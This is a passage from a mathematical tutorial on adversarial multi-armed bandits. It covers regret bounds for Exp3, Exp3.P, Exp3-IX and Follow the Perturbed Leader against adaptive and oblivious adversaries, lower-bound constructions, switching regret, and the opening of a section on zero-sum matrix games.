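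With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.008 and the lower bound is about 16, well below Exp3's upper bound of 679. In their dependence on $K$ and $T$, the two bounds differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$, about 1.5 here, so most of the gap comes from the constants.

Random tables also give a lower bound for expert advice. Suppose there are 10 actions and 1,000 experts, and the rounds are divided into three equal blocks. Each block has its own randomly chosen good action, and each expert recommends one action throughout each block. The experts cover all $10^3 = 1{,}000$ sequences of three actions, so one of them recommends the good action in every block. The algorithm has to solve three separate bandit problems of length $T/3$, and its regret is of order $3\sqrt{KT/3} = \sqrt{3KT}$. In general, the number of blocks is $\ln N/\ln K$, and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln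 N/\ln K}$, which is smaller than Exp4's upper bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

Chase, Ito and Mehalel closed the gap in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) by proving that the best achievable expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$ when there are more experts than actions. Satyen Kale had found an algorithm with this regret in 2014, which slightly improved on Exp4's guarantee. In the example, $\ln N$ is 6.9 and $\ln(N/K)$ is 4.6.

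Their lower bound uses an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices, rather than a random table. The adversary arranges almost all the actions in pairs and assigns a group of experts to each pair. In every round, exactly one action in each pair has a loss of 0, and each expert in the group recommends one of the two actions. One expert in one group is right slightly more than half the time, and the learner has to find that expert's pair. The adversary slows this search by repeating the old advice for a pair until the learner plays one of its two actions, so the learner can make progress on a pair only by playing it.

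The advice depends on the learner's choices, so the averaging argument has no distribution over fixed tables to apply to. The proof of Chase and colleagues therefore settles the question only for adaptive adversaries. Shinji Ito had earlier proved the same lower bound without an adaptive adversary, but only for learners whose choice in each round ignores that round's advice.

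## Does a guarantee for fixed costs survive an opponent who reacts?

Researchers prove many regret bounds only for fixed tables of costs, which are easier to analyse. Under full feedback, such a bound also holds against every adaptive adversary if the algorithm's probabilities depend only on past costs and not on its own past draws. Bandit algorithms do not meet this condition, and for Exp3 only a bound on pseudo-regret still holds against adaptive adversaries.

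### When the probabilities depend only on past costs

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove the positive result as a lemma. Suppose an algorithm with full feedback computes its probabilities $p_t$ from the costs of rounds 1 to $t-1$ alone, and then draws $a_t$ with fresh randomness. Suppose also that its expected regret is at most $B$ on every fixed table. Then in every run against an adaptive adversary,

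$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p_t(a)\,c_t(a) \;-\; \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a) \;\le\; B.$$

To see why, let an adaptive adversary play against the algorithm and record the resulting table of costs. Then give this table to a second copy of the algorithm, as a deterministic oblivious adversary would. The copy may draw different actions, but in each round it has seen the same costs, so it uses the same probabilities. Its expected total cost is therefore the first term above, and the bound for fixed tables applies to it. This is true even if the adversary chose the table in response to the draws, because $B$ holds for every table.

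The first term is the algorithm's average cost under $p_t$, whereas the algorithm actually pays $c_t(a_t)$. The difference between the two averages zero in each round, because the adversary sets the costs before the draw. The expected regret is therefore also at most $B$. The difference in a single run is also small. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, which limits how far sums of this kind stray from zero, the regret satisfies

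$$R(T) \;\le\; B + \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, $B$ is about 107 for Hedge. Choosing $\delta = 0.01$ adds about 152, so the regret is at most 259 in at least 99% of runs.

The lemma adds little for Hedge, whose proof already covers every sequence of costs. It is more useful for Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to each action's total cost so far and plays the action with the lowest sum. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the algorithm draws new noise in every round, uniformly between 0 and $\sqrt{TK}$, its expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{TK}$ on every fixed table. The algorithm's action probabilities depend on the past costs and the distribution of the noise, but not on the noise it drew earlier, so the lemma extends the bound to adaptive adversaries.

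### Noise drawn only once

In the online routing example, Follow the Perturbed Leader drew its noise only once, before the first round. Devroye, Lugosi and Neu (2013) mention this variant in *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation*, in a setting with an oblivious adversary. When the table of costs is fixed, it has the same expected total cost as the version that draws fresh noise each round, because the expected total is the sum of the expected costs of the rounds, and each of these depends only on the distribution of that round's noise. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's proof for fresh noise replaces it with a single draw to simplify the calculation.

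Against an adaptive adversary, however, reusing the noise fails badly. Suppose there are two actions, with noise $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Let $G$ be the total cost of action 1 so far minus that of action 2. The algorithm plays action 1 when $G$ is below the threshold $Z_2 - Z_1$, and action 2 otherwise. The adversary does not know this threshold but can find it.

1. In the first round, both actions cost 0, and the adversary sees which one the algorithm plays. Suppose it is action 1. (The other case is the mirror image.)
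2. In each following round, action 1 costs 1 and action 2 costs 0, until the algorithm switches to action 2. $G$ rises by 1 per round, so the switch reveals which two neighbouring whole numbers the threshold lies between.
3. From then on, the adversary can predict every choice. It sets a cost of 1 for the action the algorithm is about to play and 0 for the other.

The algorithm pays 1 in every round except the first and the one in which it switches, so its total cost is at least $T-2$. In each round after the first, exactly one action costs 1. The totals of the two actions therefore add up to $T-1$, and the lower one is at most $(T-1)/2$. The regret is at least

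$$(T-2) - \frac{T-1}{2} = \frac{T-3}{2}.$$

With 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 4,999, compared with a bound of 283 on fixed tables. Changing the noise distribution does not help, because the argument works for any threshold.

Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, warn that an adaptive adversary may work out the initial noise in this way. They prove that their regret bounds hold against adaptive adversaries if the algorithm draws independent noise in each round. The adversary then learns nothing about the next draw from past choices. With reused noise, the probability of playing action 1 may be one half before the game but 0 or 1 after enough observations. Because this probability depends on the algorithm's past choices, the lemma does not apply.

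Devroye and colleagues' main algorithm lies between the two versions. In each round, it adds a new random step to each action's accumulated noise. On a fixed table, it changes its action about $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ times on average, which is useful if switching is penalized.

No algorithm can combine so few switches with low regret against every adaptive adversary. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round after the first, the action the algorithm played in the previous round has cost 1 and the other has cost 0. The algorithm then incurs a cost of 1 whenever it repeats an action. If it switches $S$ times in $T$ rounds, its total cost is at least $T-1-S$, while the better action has total cost at most $(T-1)/2$. Its regret is therefore at least $(T-1)/2 - S$, so low regret requires switching in about half of all rounds or more.

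### Bandit feedback

A bandit algorithm sees only the costs of the actions it draws, so its probabilities depend on its draws. A second copy of the algorithm playing on the same table would see different entries and compute different probabilities, so the proof of the lemma fails.

Poland's *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits* (2005) describes how this problem affected earlier work on Follow the Perturbed Leader. Some researchers considered only oblivious adversaries, while others accepted weaker bounds against adaptive ones. Brendan McMahan and Avrim Blum, for example, obtained regret of order $T^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln T}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$.

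Poland removed this loss by comparing the algorithm, which draws new noise in every round, with an imaginary one that uses a single draw throughout. Given the history, both have the same expected cost in the next round because their noise has the same distribution. Nobody runs the imaginary algorithm, so it makes no choices that could reveal its noise to an adversary. The standard analysis for a single draw of noise therefore applies to it, and the resulting bound also holds for the real algorithm.

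Poland's bound is $4(TK\sqrt{\ln K})^{2/3}$ for a version that learns only from randomly chosen exploration rounds. It compares the algorithm's expected cost with that of each fixed action separately, so it bounds pseudo-regret. A version that uses every observation improves the order to $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. However, it needs its own action probabilities, and estimating them accurately enough takes on the order of $t^2\ln t$ samples in round $t$.

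### Exp3 when the true costs react

Only the last step of the Exp3 proof requires the true costs to be fixed. Against an adaptive adversary, the bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ therefore still holds, but only for pseudo-regret.

To see what is missing for expected regret, let $C(a)$ be the total true cost of action $a$, $\hat C(a)$ its total fake cost, and $a^*$ the best-observed arm of a run. The regret in that run is

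$$R(T) = \Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a_t) - \hat C(a^*)\Big] + \Big[\hat C(a^*) - C(a^*)\Big].$$

The first bracket is at most the fake regret, which averages at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$. The second bracket is the amount by which the fake costs overstate the total cost of the best-observed arm. The fake costs are still unbiased, so the error in the total averages zero for any action chosen in advance. On a fixed table, this includes the best-observed arm, because it is the same action in every run. But an adaptive adversary can make an action the best-observed arm in exactly those runs in which the fake costs have overstated its total.

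These errors can be very large. If an action has probability $p$ and true cost $c$, the variance of its fake cost is $c^2(1-p)/p$. For a true cost of 1, the variance is 99 when $p = 0.01$ and 9,999 when $p = 0.0001$. Exp3 makes high-cost actions very unlikely, so variances this large do occur.

### A fixed table on which Exp3 sometimes fails

Even on a fixed table, this variance can ruin individual runs. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *The Exp3 Algorithm* (2020), a chapter of their textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, includes an exercise that proves this for two actions, with a constant $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2.

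| | Cost of action 1 | Cost of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the rounds | 0 | $\alpha$ |
| Second half of the rounds | 1 | 0 |

For example, with 10,000 rounds and $\alpha = 0.285$, Exp3's parameter $\eta$ is about 0.0083. In the first half, every draw of action 2 lowers its probability, which reaches about 0.002 after about 290 draws. After that, a single draw has a drastic effect.

| Probability of action 2 | Fake cost if Exp3 draws it | Probability after the draw |
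|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 143 | 0.0006 |
| 0.0006 | 466 | 0.000013 |
| 0.000013 | 22,600 | practically 0 |

The true total cost of action 2 in the first half is 1,425. The draw in the last row would add more than fifteen times that amount to action 2's fake total, but Exp3 is unlikely to make this draw within 5,000 rounds.

Suppose Exp3 stops drawing action 2 when its probability is 0.0006. The fake total of action 2 is then about 889, well below its true total. In the second half, the fake total of action 1 grows by about 1 per round, so Exp3 moves to action 2 after roughly 889 rounds. Exp3's total cost is about 970, while action 2's is 1,425 over the whole game, so the regret is about −450.

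Suppose Exp3 makes the rare draw. The fake total of action 1 can grow by only about 5,000 in the second half, so it never catches up with action 2's. Exp3 plays action 1 to the end and loses 1 in each of the last 5,000 rounds. Its regret is about 3,660, while the bound on its expected regret is 167.

The proof chooses $\alpha$ so that the probability of action 2 falls to exactly $1/(8T)$, which happens within the first quarter of the game with probability at least one half. Exp3 then has about a 1/32 chance of drawing action 2 again in the next quarter. If it does, that draw has a fake cost of at least $2T$, and the probability of action 2 stays low afterwards. Lattimore and Szepesvári conclude that for every large enough $T$ and reasonable choices of $\eta$, there is a fixed table on which Exp3's regret is at least $T/4$ with probability greater than 1/131.

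This does not contradict the bound on expected regret, because the many runs with negative regret offset the few with very high regret. Markov's inequality does not rule out these bad runs. It implies that a quantity with a small average is rarely large, but only if the quantity is never negative, and regret can be negative.

The result concerns Exp3 without uniform exploration, and it shows that some table is bad, not that most are. The adversary must also know $\eta$ and $T$ to choose $\alpha$.

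### How an adaptive adversary exploits the rare draw

An adaptive adversary can prevent the offsetting. It uses the same costs in the first half and then checks how often Exp3 has drawn action 2. If Exp3 has made the rare draw, the adversary continues with the second half of the table. Otherwise, both actions cost 0 for the rest of the game.

| | Runs with the rare draw | All other runs |
|---|---|---|
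| Total cost of action 1 | $T/2$ | 0 |
| Total cost of action 2 | $\alpha T/2$, at most $T/4$ | $\alpha T/2$ |
| Total cost of Exp3 | almost always at least $T/2$ | small |
| Regret | almost always at least $T/4$ | small, never negative |

In the runs without the rare draw, action 1 has zero cost, so the regret equals Exp3's total cost and cannot be negative. These runs therefore cannot offset the high regret in the others. For large $T$, the expected regret is at least about $T/4 \times 1/131$, or $T/524$, so it grows in proportion to $T$.

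Exp3's pseudo-regret against this adversary is still at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$. The draw is rare enough that action 1 has the lower expected total cost, and in the runs where it occurs, Exp3's total cost is barely higher than action 1's. Exp3's cost looks high only in comparison with the best-observed arm, which is action 2 in those runs.

The same thing can happen in a repeated game. The adversary uses only three pairs of costs for the two actions: $(0,\alpha)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. These could be the three columns of a payoff table, so an opponent with three moves could play this strategy.

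### Which guarantee Exp3 has in games

In his chapter on games, Slivkins names Exp3 as an algorithm that meets the low-regret condition his theorems require. But in his chapter on adversarial bandits, he proves the Exp3 bound only for costs fixed in advance, and an opponent in a repeated game is adaptive.

Whether Exp3 meets the low-regret condition depends on the kind of regret. Its pseudo-regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ against every adaptive opponent. Without exploration, however, its expected regret against the best-observed arm can be high, as the three-move opponent shows.

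The original Exp3 of Auer and colleagues meets the stricter condition, but at a slower rate. It explores uniformly with probability $\gamma$ in each round, which limits the variance of each fake cost to $K/\gamma$ and the variance of the total over $T$ rounds to $KT/\gamma$. With $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ and a fixed number of actions, the error in a total fake cost is typically at most of order $T^{3/4}$. This limits the second bracket in the formula for $R(T)$, so the expected regret also grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$.

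Exploration at this rate cannot restore $\sqrt T$ regret. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Dani and Hayes, 2006) describes adaptive payouts under which the algorithm of Auer and colleagues has expected regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$.

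## How do bandit algorithms get guarantees against adaptive adversaries?

Exp3 can have high expected regret against an adaptive adversary because its fake costs sometimes greatly overstate the total cost of the action that turns out best. An algorithm can limit these errors by drawing rarely chosen actions more often, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. It can also lower the fake costs of those actions, which gives regret of order $\sqrt T$, nearly as low as against a fixed cost table.

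### More uniform exploration

The original Exp3 draws an action uniformly at random with probability $\gamma$ in each round, which typically keeps the error in each action's total fake cost below about $\sqrt{KT/\gamma}$. This holds even against an adaptive adversary, because each round's error averages zero given the history, so errors in different rounds are uncorrelated. The largest of the $K$ errors is greater by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$, which the next calculation leaves out.

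Exploration itself costs up to 1 in each exploring round, or $\gamma T$ in total. The extra regret is thus about

$$\gamma T + \sqrt{KT/\gamma}.$$

Setting $\gamma = (K/T)^{1/3}$ makes both terms equal to $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm explores in 10% of rounds and each term is 1,000. With a million rounds, each term is about 21,500, while Exp3's bound on pseudo-regret is about 6,800. The $T^{2/3}$ growth matches the lower bound that Dani and Hayes gave for the algorithm of Auer and colleagues.

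Uniform exploration limits both overestimates and underestimates of the costs, which is more than the proof requires. Regret rises only if the fake costs *overstate* the total cost of the best-observed arm. An algorithm can therefore tolerate large errors if it shifts its estimates so that nearly all of them are too low.

### Exp3.P: a bonus for uncertainty

Auer and colleagues introduced this idea with Exp3.P. They worked with rewards, where the harmful error is an estimate that is too low, so they raised the estimates. If $\hat r_t(a)$ is the usual estimate (the observed reward divided by its probability, or 0 for actions not drawn), Exp3.P uses

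$$\tilde r_t(a) = \hat r_t(a) + \frac{\beta}{p_t(a)},$$

where $\beta$ is a small positive number. Every action receives this bonus in every round, and the bonus is largest for the least likely actions, whose estimates are the least reliable.

The variance of $\hat r_t(a)$ is at most $1/p_t(a)$. Let $V(a)$ be the sum of $1/p_t(a)$ over all rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the unbiased estimates of every action fall short of its true total reward by at most

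$$\beta V(a) + \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

The bonuses for action $a$ add up to $\beta V(a)$. With them included, the shortfall is at most $\ln(K/\delta)/\beta$, no matter how rarely the algorithm drew $a$.

The bonuses distort the algorithm's choices only slightly. The average bonus in a round, weighted by the algorithm's probabilities, is $\sum_a p_t(a)\cdot\beta/p_t(a) = \beta K$, because large bonuses go to actions with small probabilities. Over $T$ rounds this adds $\beta KT$. Choosing $\beta = \sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/(KT)}$ makes the distortion and the remaining shortfall both equal to $\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$, which is the order of Exp3.P's regret bound.

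Exp3.P still explores uniformly, to keep its estimates within a limited range. In the version in Farina's (2024) lecture notes, *Learning in games*, the exploration rate is $\sqrt{K/T}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm explores in about 3% of rounds, which adds at most 316 to the regret. But this added regret keeps growing throughout the game, because if most actions are bad, the algorithm goes on drawing them long after it has found the good ones.

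### Exp3-IX: a constant in the denominator

Many researchers believed that guarantees of this kind required uniform exploration. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that they do not. The algorithm, Exp3-IX (for "implicit exploration"), runs Hedge on the fake costs

$$\tilde c_t(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c_t(a)}{p_t(a)+\theta} & \text{if } a = a_t,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and always follows Hedge's probabilities. The only change from Exp3 is the small constant $\theta$, which Neu sets to half of Hedge's parameter $\eta$.

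The average fake cost of an action is now $c_t(a)\cdot p_t(a)/(p_t(a)+\theta)$, which is below the true cost. If $p_t(a)$ is much larger than $\theta$, the difference is negligible. If $p_t(a)$ equals $\theta$, the average fake cost is half the true cost, and it approaches zero as $p_t(a)$ shrinks further.

The constant also limits the damage from a single draw. A fake cost is at most $1/\theta = 2/\eta$, so one draw can shrink an action's weight to no less than $e^{-2}$ (about 0.14) of its previous value. In the earlier two-action example, one rare draw under plain Exp3 cut the probability of action 2 from about 0.0006 to 0.000013. With $\theta \approx 0.0042$, the same draw has a fake cost of about 60 instead of 466, and the probability falls only to about 0.00036.

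### Why the fake costs rarely overstate the true ones

Estimates that are too low on average can still occasionally be far too high. Neu controls these overestimates with an exponential inequality. Let $\hat c_t(a)$ be Exp3's original fake cost, without $\theta$.

1. True costs are at most 1, so replacing $\theta$ by $\theta c_t(a)$ in the denominator can only increase the fake cost. The elementary inequality $z/(1+z/2) \le \ln(1+z)$, with $z = 2\theta c_t(a)/p_t(a)$, then gives
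$$e^{2\theta \tilde c_t(a)} \le 1 + 2\theta\,\hat c_t(a).$$
2. Given the history, $\hat c_t(a)$ averages $c_t(a)$. Since $1+x \le e^x$, the left-hand side therefore averages at most $e^{2\theta c_t(a)}$. In other words, $e^{2\theta(\tilde c_t(a) - c_t(a))}$ averages at most 1.
3. Multiply these factors over all rounds. Each one averages at most 1 given everything that came before, so the product, $Z(a) = e^{2\theta\sum_t(\tilde c_t(a)-c_t(a))}$, also averages at most 1.
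4. $Z(a)$ is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies: $Z(a)$ exceeds $K/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/K$. Taking logarithms,
$$\sum_{t=1}^T \tilde c_t(a) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^T c_t(a) + \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2\theta}$$
except with probability at most $\delta/K$.
5. There are $K$ actions, and the chance that the inequality fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is $\delta$. This step is called a union bound.

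With probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality holds for all $K$ actions in the same run, so it holds for whichever action turns out to be best. The adversary may use its knowledge of the draws to decide which action that is, but in these runs no action is badly overestimated. The proof only requires the adversary to set $c_t(a)$ before the draw in round $t$, so that $c_t(a)$ is a fixed number in step 2.

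In the two-action example, $\ln(K/\delta)/(2\theta)$ is about 636 for $\delta = 0.01$. The true total loss of action 2 in the first half is 1,425, so in at least 99% of runs its estimated total loss is at most 1,425 + 636 = 2,061. In the second half, the estimated total loss of action 1 grows by about 1 per round and catches up within roughly 2,070 rounds. Exp3-IX then moves to action 2, whereas plain Exp3 never did after the rare draw.

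### From fake costs to true regret

Two more facts complete the regret bound. Exp3-IX's true cost in a round is slightly higher than its average fake cost, because

$$c_t(a_t) = \sum_a p_t(a)\,\tilde c_t(a) + \theta\sum_a \tilde c_t(a).$$

The squared-cost term in Hedge's bound is also easy to control. Since $p_t(a)\,\tilde c_t(a)$ is at most 1, the sum of $p_t(a)\,\tilde c_t(a)^2$ over the actions is at most the sum of the fake costs themselves. With $\theta = \eta/2$, Hedge's bound for arbitrary non-negative costs then gives, in every run,

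$$R(T) \;\le\; \big[\tilde C(a^*) - C(a^*)\big] + \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta\sum_a \tilde C(a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best-observed arm, $C(a)$ the total true cost of an action and $\tilde C(a)$ its total fake cost.

Neu's inequality bounds the bracket. Applied to the sum over all actions, the same argument shows that $\sum_a\tilde C(a)$ is at most $KT + \ln(1/\delta)/\eta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Allowing each of the two inequalities to fail with probability $\delta/2$ gives

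$$R(T) \;\le\; \frac{\ln K + \ln(2K/\delta)}{\eta} + \eta KT + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/(KT)}$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$. Neu's leading constant is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, compared with 5.15 in the best earlier bound.

Neu also simulated the algorithms with 10 actions over a million rounds. Eight actions had an average loss of 0.5, and a ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so a good algorithm had to respond to the change. Neu ran each algorithm 50 times at many learning rates. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P and was far less sensitive to the learning rate than Exp3. In several experiments it still drew every action roughly $\sqrt T$ times, although nothing in the algorithm forces it to. Neu left open whether near-optimal guarantees require that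 many draws.

### From high probability to expected regret

Farina ranks three kinds of guarantee from weakest to strongest: pseudo-regret bounds, expected-regret bounds, and high-probability bounds. A high-probability bound implies a bound on expected regret because regret is at most $T$. If the algorithm is run with failure probability $\delta = 1/T$, the runs in which the bound fails add at most $T\cdot\frac1T = 1$ to the expected regret, which is then of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$.

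Exp3-IX avoids the extra $\ln T$. With $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, the algorithm does not use $\delta$ at all, so the bound holds for every $\delta$ in the same run:

$$R(T) \le A + B\ln\frac{2}{\delta}, \qquad A = 2\sqrt{2KT\ln K}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\frac{KT}{2\ln K}} + 1.$$

The probability that the regret exceeds $A + Bu$ is therefore at most $2e^{-u}$ for every $u$. Adding up these probabilities over all $u \ge 0$ gives

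$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\le\; A + (1+\ln 2)\,B,$$

which is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$.

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, $A$ is about 1,357 and $B$ about 148. The regret is at most about 2,143 in 99% of runs, and the expected regret is at most about 1,608. Exp3's bound of 679 is lower, but against an adaptive adversary it covers only pseudo-regret. With a million rounds, the bound on expected regret is about 16,100, or 0.016 per round.

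### The price on easy problems

Guarantees against adaptive adversaries increase an algorithm's regret on problems where each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Algorithms specialised for these problems have pseudo-regret of order $\ln T$. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) designed an algorithm with pseudo-regret of order $(\ln T)^2$ on these problems and, with high probability, regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, against adaptive adversaries. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, proved that an algorithm with pseudo-regret of order $(\ln T)^\beta$ on these problems, where $\beta < 2$, cannot keep such a guarantee. For every $\alpha < 1$, some adaptive adversary forces its expected regret to grow at least as fast as $T^\alpha$.

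Auer and Chiang's proof uses two actions. Action 1 always has a loss of 1/2, and action 2 has a loss of 0 or 1 at random, with an average of 5/8. An algorithm with pseudo-regret of order $(\ln T)^\beta$ can draw action 2 only about that many times. The proof divides the game into about $\ln T$ phases, each three times as long as the one before. In at least one phase, the algorithm draws action 2 only about $(\ln T)^{\beta-1}$ times on average. From the start of that phase, the adversary lowers the average loss of action 2 to 3/8.

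The probability that so few draws fail to reveal the change is about $e^{-k(\ln T)^{\beta-1}}$ for some constant $k$. When $\beta < 2$, this probability shrinks more slowly than any power of $1/T$. If the algorithm misses the change, its regret is proportional to the length of the phase, because all the earlier phases together are only half as long. When $\beta = 2$, the algorithm can draw action 2 often enough in every phase to make a miss extremely unlikely.

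If the algorithm does notice the change, it could switch to action 2 and end with negative regret, which would offset its regret in other runs. The adaptive adversary prevents this by raising the loss of action 2 again once the algorithm has drawn it more than a set number of times in that phase.

Bounds on pseudo-regret avoid this extra factor of $\ln T$, because runs with negative regret can offset runs with high regret. Auer and Chiang's algorithm, SAPO, has pseudo-regret of order $\ln T$ on independent losses and $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ against adaptive adversaries. With a million rounds, $\ln T$ is about 14 and $(\ln T)^2$ about 191, so the stronger guarantee makes the bound on independent losses roughly 14 times larger, ignoring constants.

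### Why the union bound costs a logarithm

The union bound adds a $\ln K$ term to the regret bound. Audibert and Bubeck had avoided this term against a deterministic oblivious adversary, with regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(1/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In 2026, Bacchiocchi and colleagues proved that the term is unavoidable against adaptive adversaries. For any algorithm, when $\delta$ is small and $T$ is large, some adaptive adversary forces regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $\delta$.

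The adversary secretly gives $K/32$ of the actions a discount, which lowers their loss by up to $\varepsilon$ per round. An action's discount ends once the algorithm has played it $4T/K$ times. The algorithm can therefore collect discounts in at most $\frac{K}{32}\cdot\frac{4T}{K} = T/8$ rounds, worth at most $\varepsilon T/8$. But if it plays any of these actions fewer than $4T/K$ times, that action offers a discount in every round, worth about $2\varepsilon T/3$ in total, and becomes the best-observed action.

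To keep its regret low, the algorithm would have to find and exhaust *every* favourable action. Finding one is easy, but finding them all requires an error rate of about $1/K$ per action, which takes about $\ln K/\varepsilon^2$ plays of each. If $\varepsilon$ is a small multiple of $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$, then $4T/K$ plays of each are too few. With probability at least 3/4, some favourable action remains unexhausted, and the regret is of order $\varepsilon T$, or $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. A fixed table could not implement this construction, because the discounts end in response to the algorithm's plays. The same construction gives the lower bound on expected regret mentioned earlier, which Exp3-IX's bound matches in order.

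Bacchiocchi and colleagues' result for ordinary bandits is a special case of their theorem on *m-set bandits*, in which the learner picks $m$ of $d$ items in each round and sees only their total loss. With 50 items and sets of five, there are about 2.1 million possible sets. Treating each set as a separate action would make the regret bound useless, and earlier algorithms that achieved the best rate had to store a weight for each set. Their algorithm stores only $d$ numbers. It subtracts a correction from the fake costs, much like Exp3.P's bonus, and keeps every item's probability away from 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\ln(K/\delta)}$, where $K$ is the number of possible sets. Their lower bound shows that this order is also optimal.

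### Comparing with actions that change

The two kinds of adversary differ more when the benchmark is harder to beat. *Switching regret* compares the algorithm with the best sequence of actions that changes at most $S$ times. Exp3.S, another variant by Auer and colleagues, achieves switching regret of order $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, if it knows $S$ in advance. But its tuning depends on $S$, and a setting that reacts quickly to changes explores too much when there are none.

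*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) gives a single algorithm that achieves this rate for every $S$ without knowing $S$, against any fixed table. It runs Exp3.S with a low learning rate and uses about half the rounds to test whether some fixed action would do better over shorter stretches. When these tests have gained enough, the algorithm restarts Exp3.S with twice the learning rate. The bound describes how regret grows, but its factor of $(\ln T)^4$, about 36,000 for a million rounds, makes it too large to be useful for games of ordinary length.

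Marinov and Zimmert (2021) proved in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* that no algorithm can achieve optimal regret against both single actions and sequences of actions with $S$ switches when the adversary is adaptive. If an algorithm's regret against single actions is at most of order $M\sqrt{KT}$, then for large enough $S$ an adaptive adversary can force switching regret of order $\frac{S}{M}\sqrt{KT}$, unless that exceeds $T$. For 100 switches, an algorithm with $M = 1$ can be forced to have switching regret of order $100\sqrt{KT}$. Reducing this to the optimal $10\sqrt{KT}$ requires $M = 10$, which makes the regret against single actions ten times larger.

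An algorithm cannot meet both targets at once, but for any one value of $S$ known in advance, it can still reach $\sqrt{SKT}$, up to logarithmic factors, against adaptive adversaries. Marinov and Zimmert's result also holds for pseudo-regret, so the gap between the two kinds of adversary remains here even under the weaker measure.

In one construction, a single action is always fairly good, and in each phase a different, hidden action is slightly better. The adversary ends the phase as soon as the algorithm has searched long enough to find the hidden action. An algorithm that searches therefore loses reward in every phase and never benefits, while one that doesn't search falls behind the best switching sequence.

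*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) shows that the same trade-off holds with only two actions, no noise in the losses and a known number of changes. It also gives an algorithm that avoids the trade-off when the table of losses is fixed. In the simplest example, action 1 always has a loss of 1/2. Action 2 has a loss of 1, except during one spell in each block of $\sqrt T$ rounds, when its loss is 0. With 10,000 rounds, there are 100 blocks of 100 rounds, and each spell lasts at most 50 rounds.

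Suppose the algorithm tries action 2 with probability 0.1 in each round. Over a whole stretch, it loses about 5 more than it would by always playing action 1. If a spell lasts 50 rounds, the algorithm finds it after about 10 and gains 1/2 in each of the remaining 40, so it ends the stretch about 15 ahead. Exploration is therefore worthwhile when spells are long, and skipping it loses little when they are short or absent. Qian and Wei's algorithm learns whether to explore. But an adaptive adversary can end each spell the moment the algorithm finds it. Exploration then gains almost nothing, and the loss from it can reach about 500 over the game, compared with a target of order $\sqrt T = 100$.

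Combining algorithms that each have guarantees against adaptive adversaries does not solve the problem either. An earlier method divides the game into blocks. For each block, Exp3 chooses a learning rate and a fresh copy of Exp3.S uses it. Marinov and Zimmert explain that Exp3's guarantee fails because an adaptive adversary can react to the copy's actions within a block. The block's loss then depends on Exp3's current choice, which the definition of an adaptive adversary rules out.

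## What does the guarantee secure for one player of a zero-sum game?

If a bandit algorithm with low regret plays one side of a repeated zero-sum game, its average loss ends up at most slightly above the minimax value, the lowest average loss that a player who knew the whole game could guarantee. The algorithm doesn't have to know the game or see the opponent's moves, and it loses less if the opponent plays badly.

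### Matrix games and the minimax value

In a matrix game, two players move at the same time. The row player, here the algorithm, picks a row $i$ of a matrix $M$, and the column player picks a column $j$. The row player loses $M(i,j)$, a number between 0 and 1. In a *zero-sum* game, the column player gains what the row player loses.

In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin, and the row player pays 1 if the sides match.

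| Row player's cost | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row player shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Row player shows tails | 0 | 1 |

A row player who always shows heads will pay 1 every time once the opponent notices, so it is better to randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's moves. If the row player uses $p$ and the column player uses $q$, the expected cost is

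$$M(p,q) = \sum_i\sum_j p(i)\,q(j)\,M(i,j).$$

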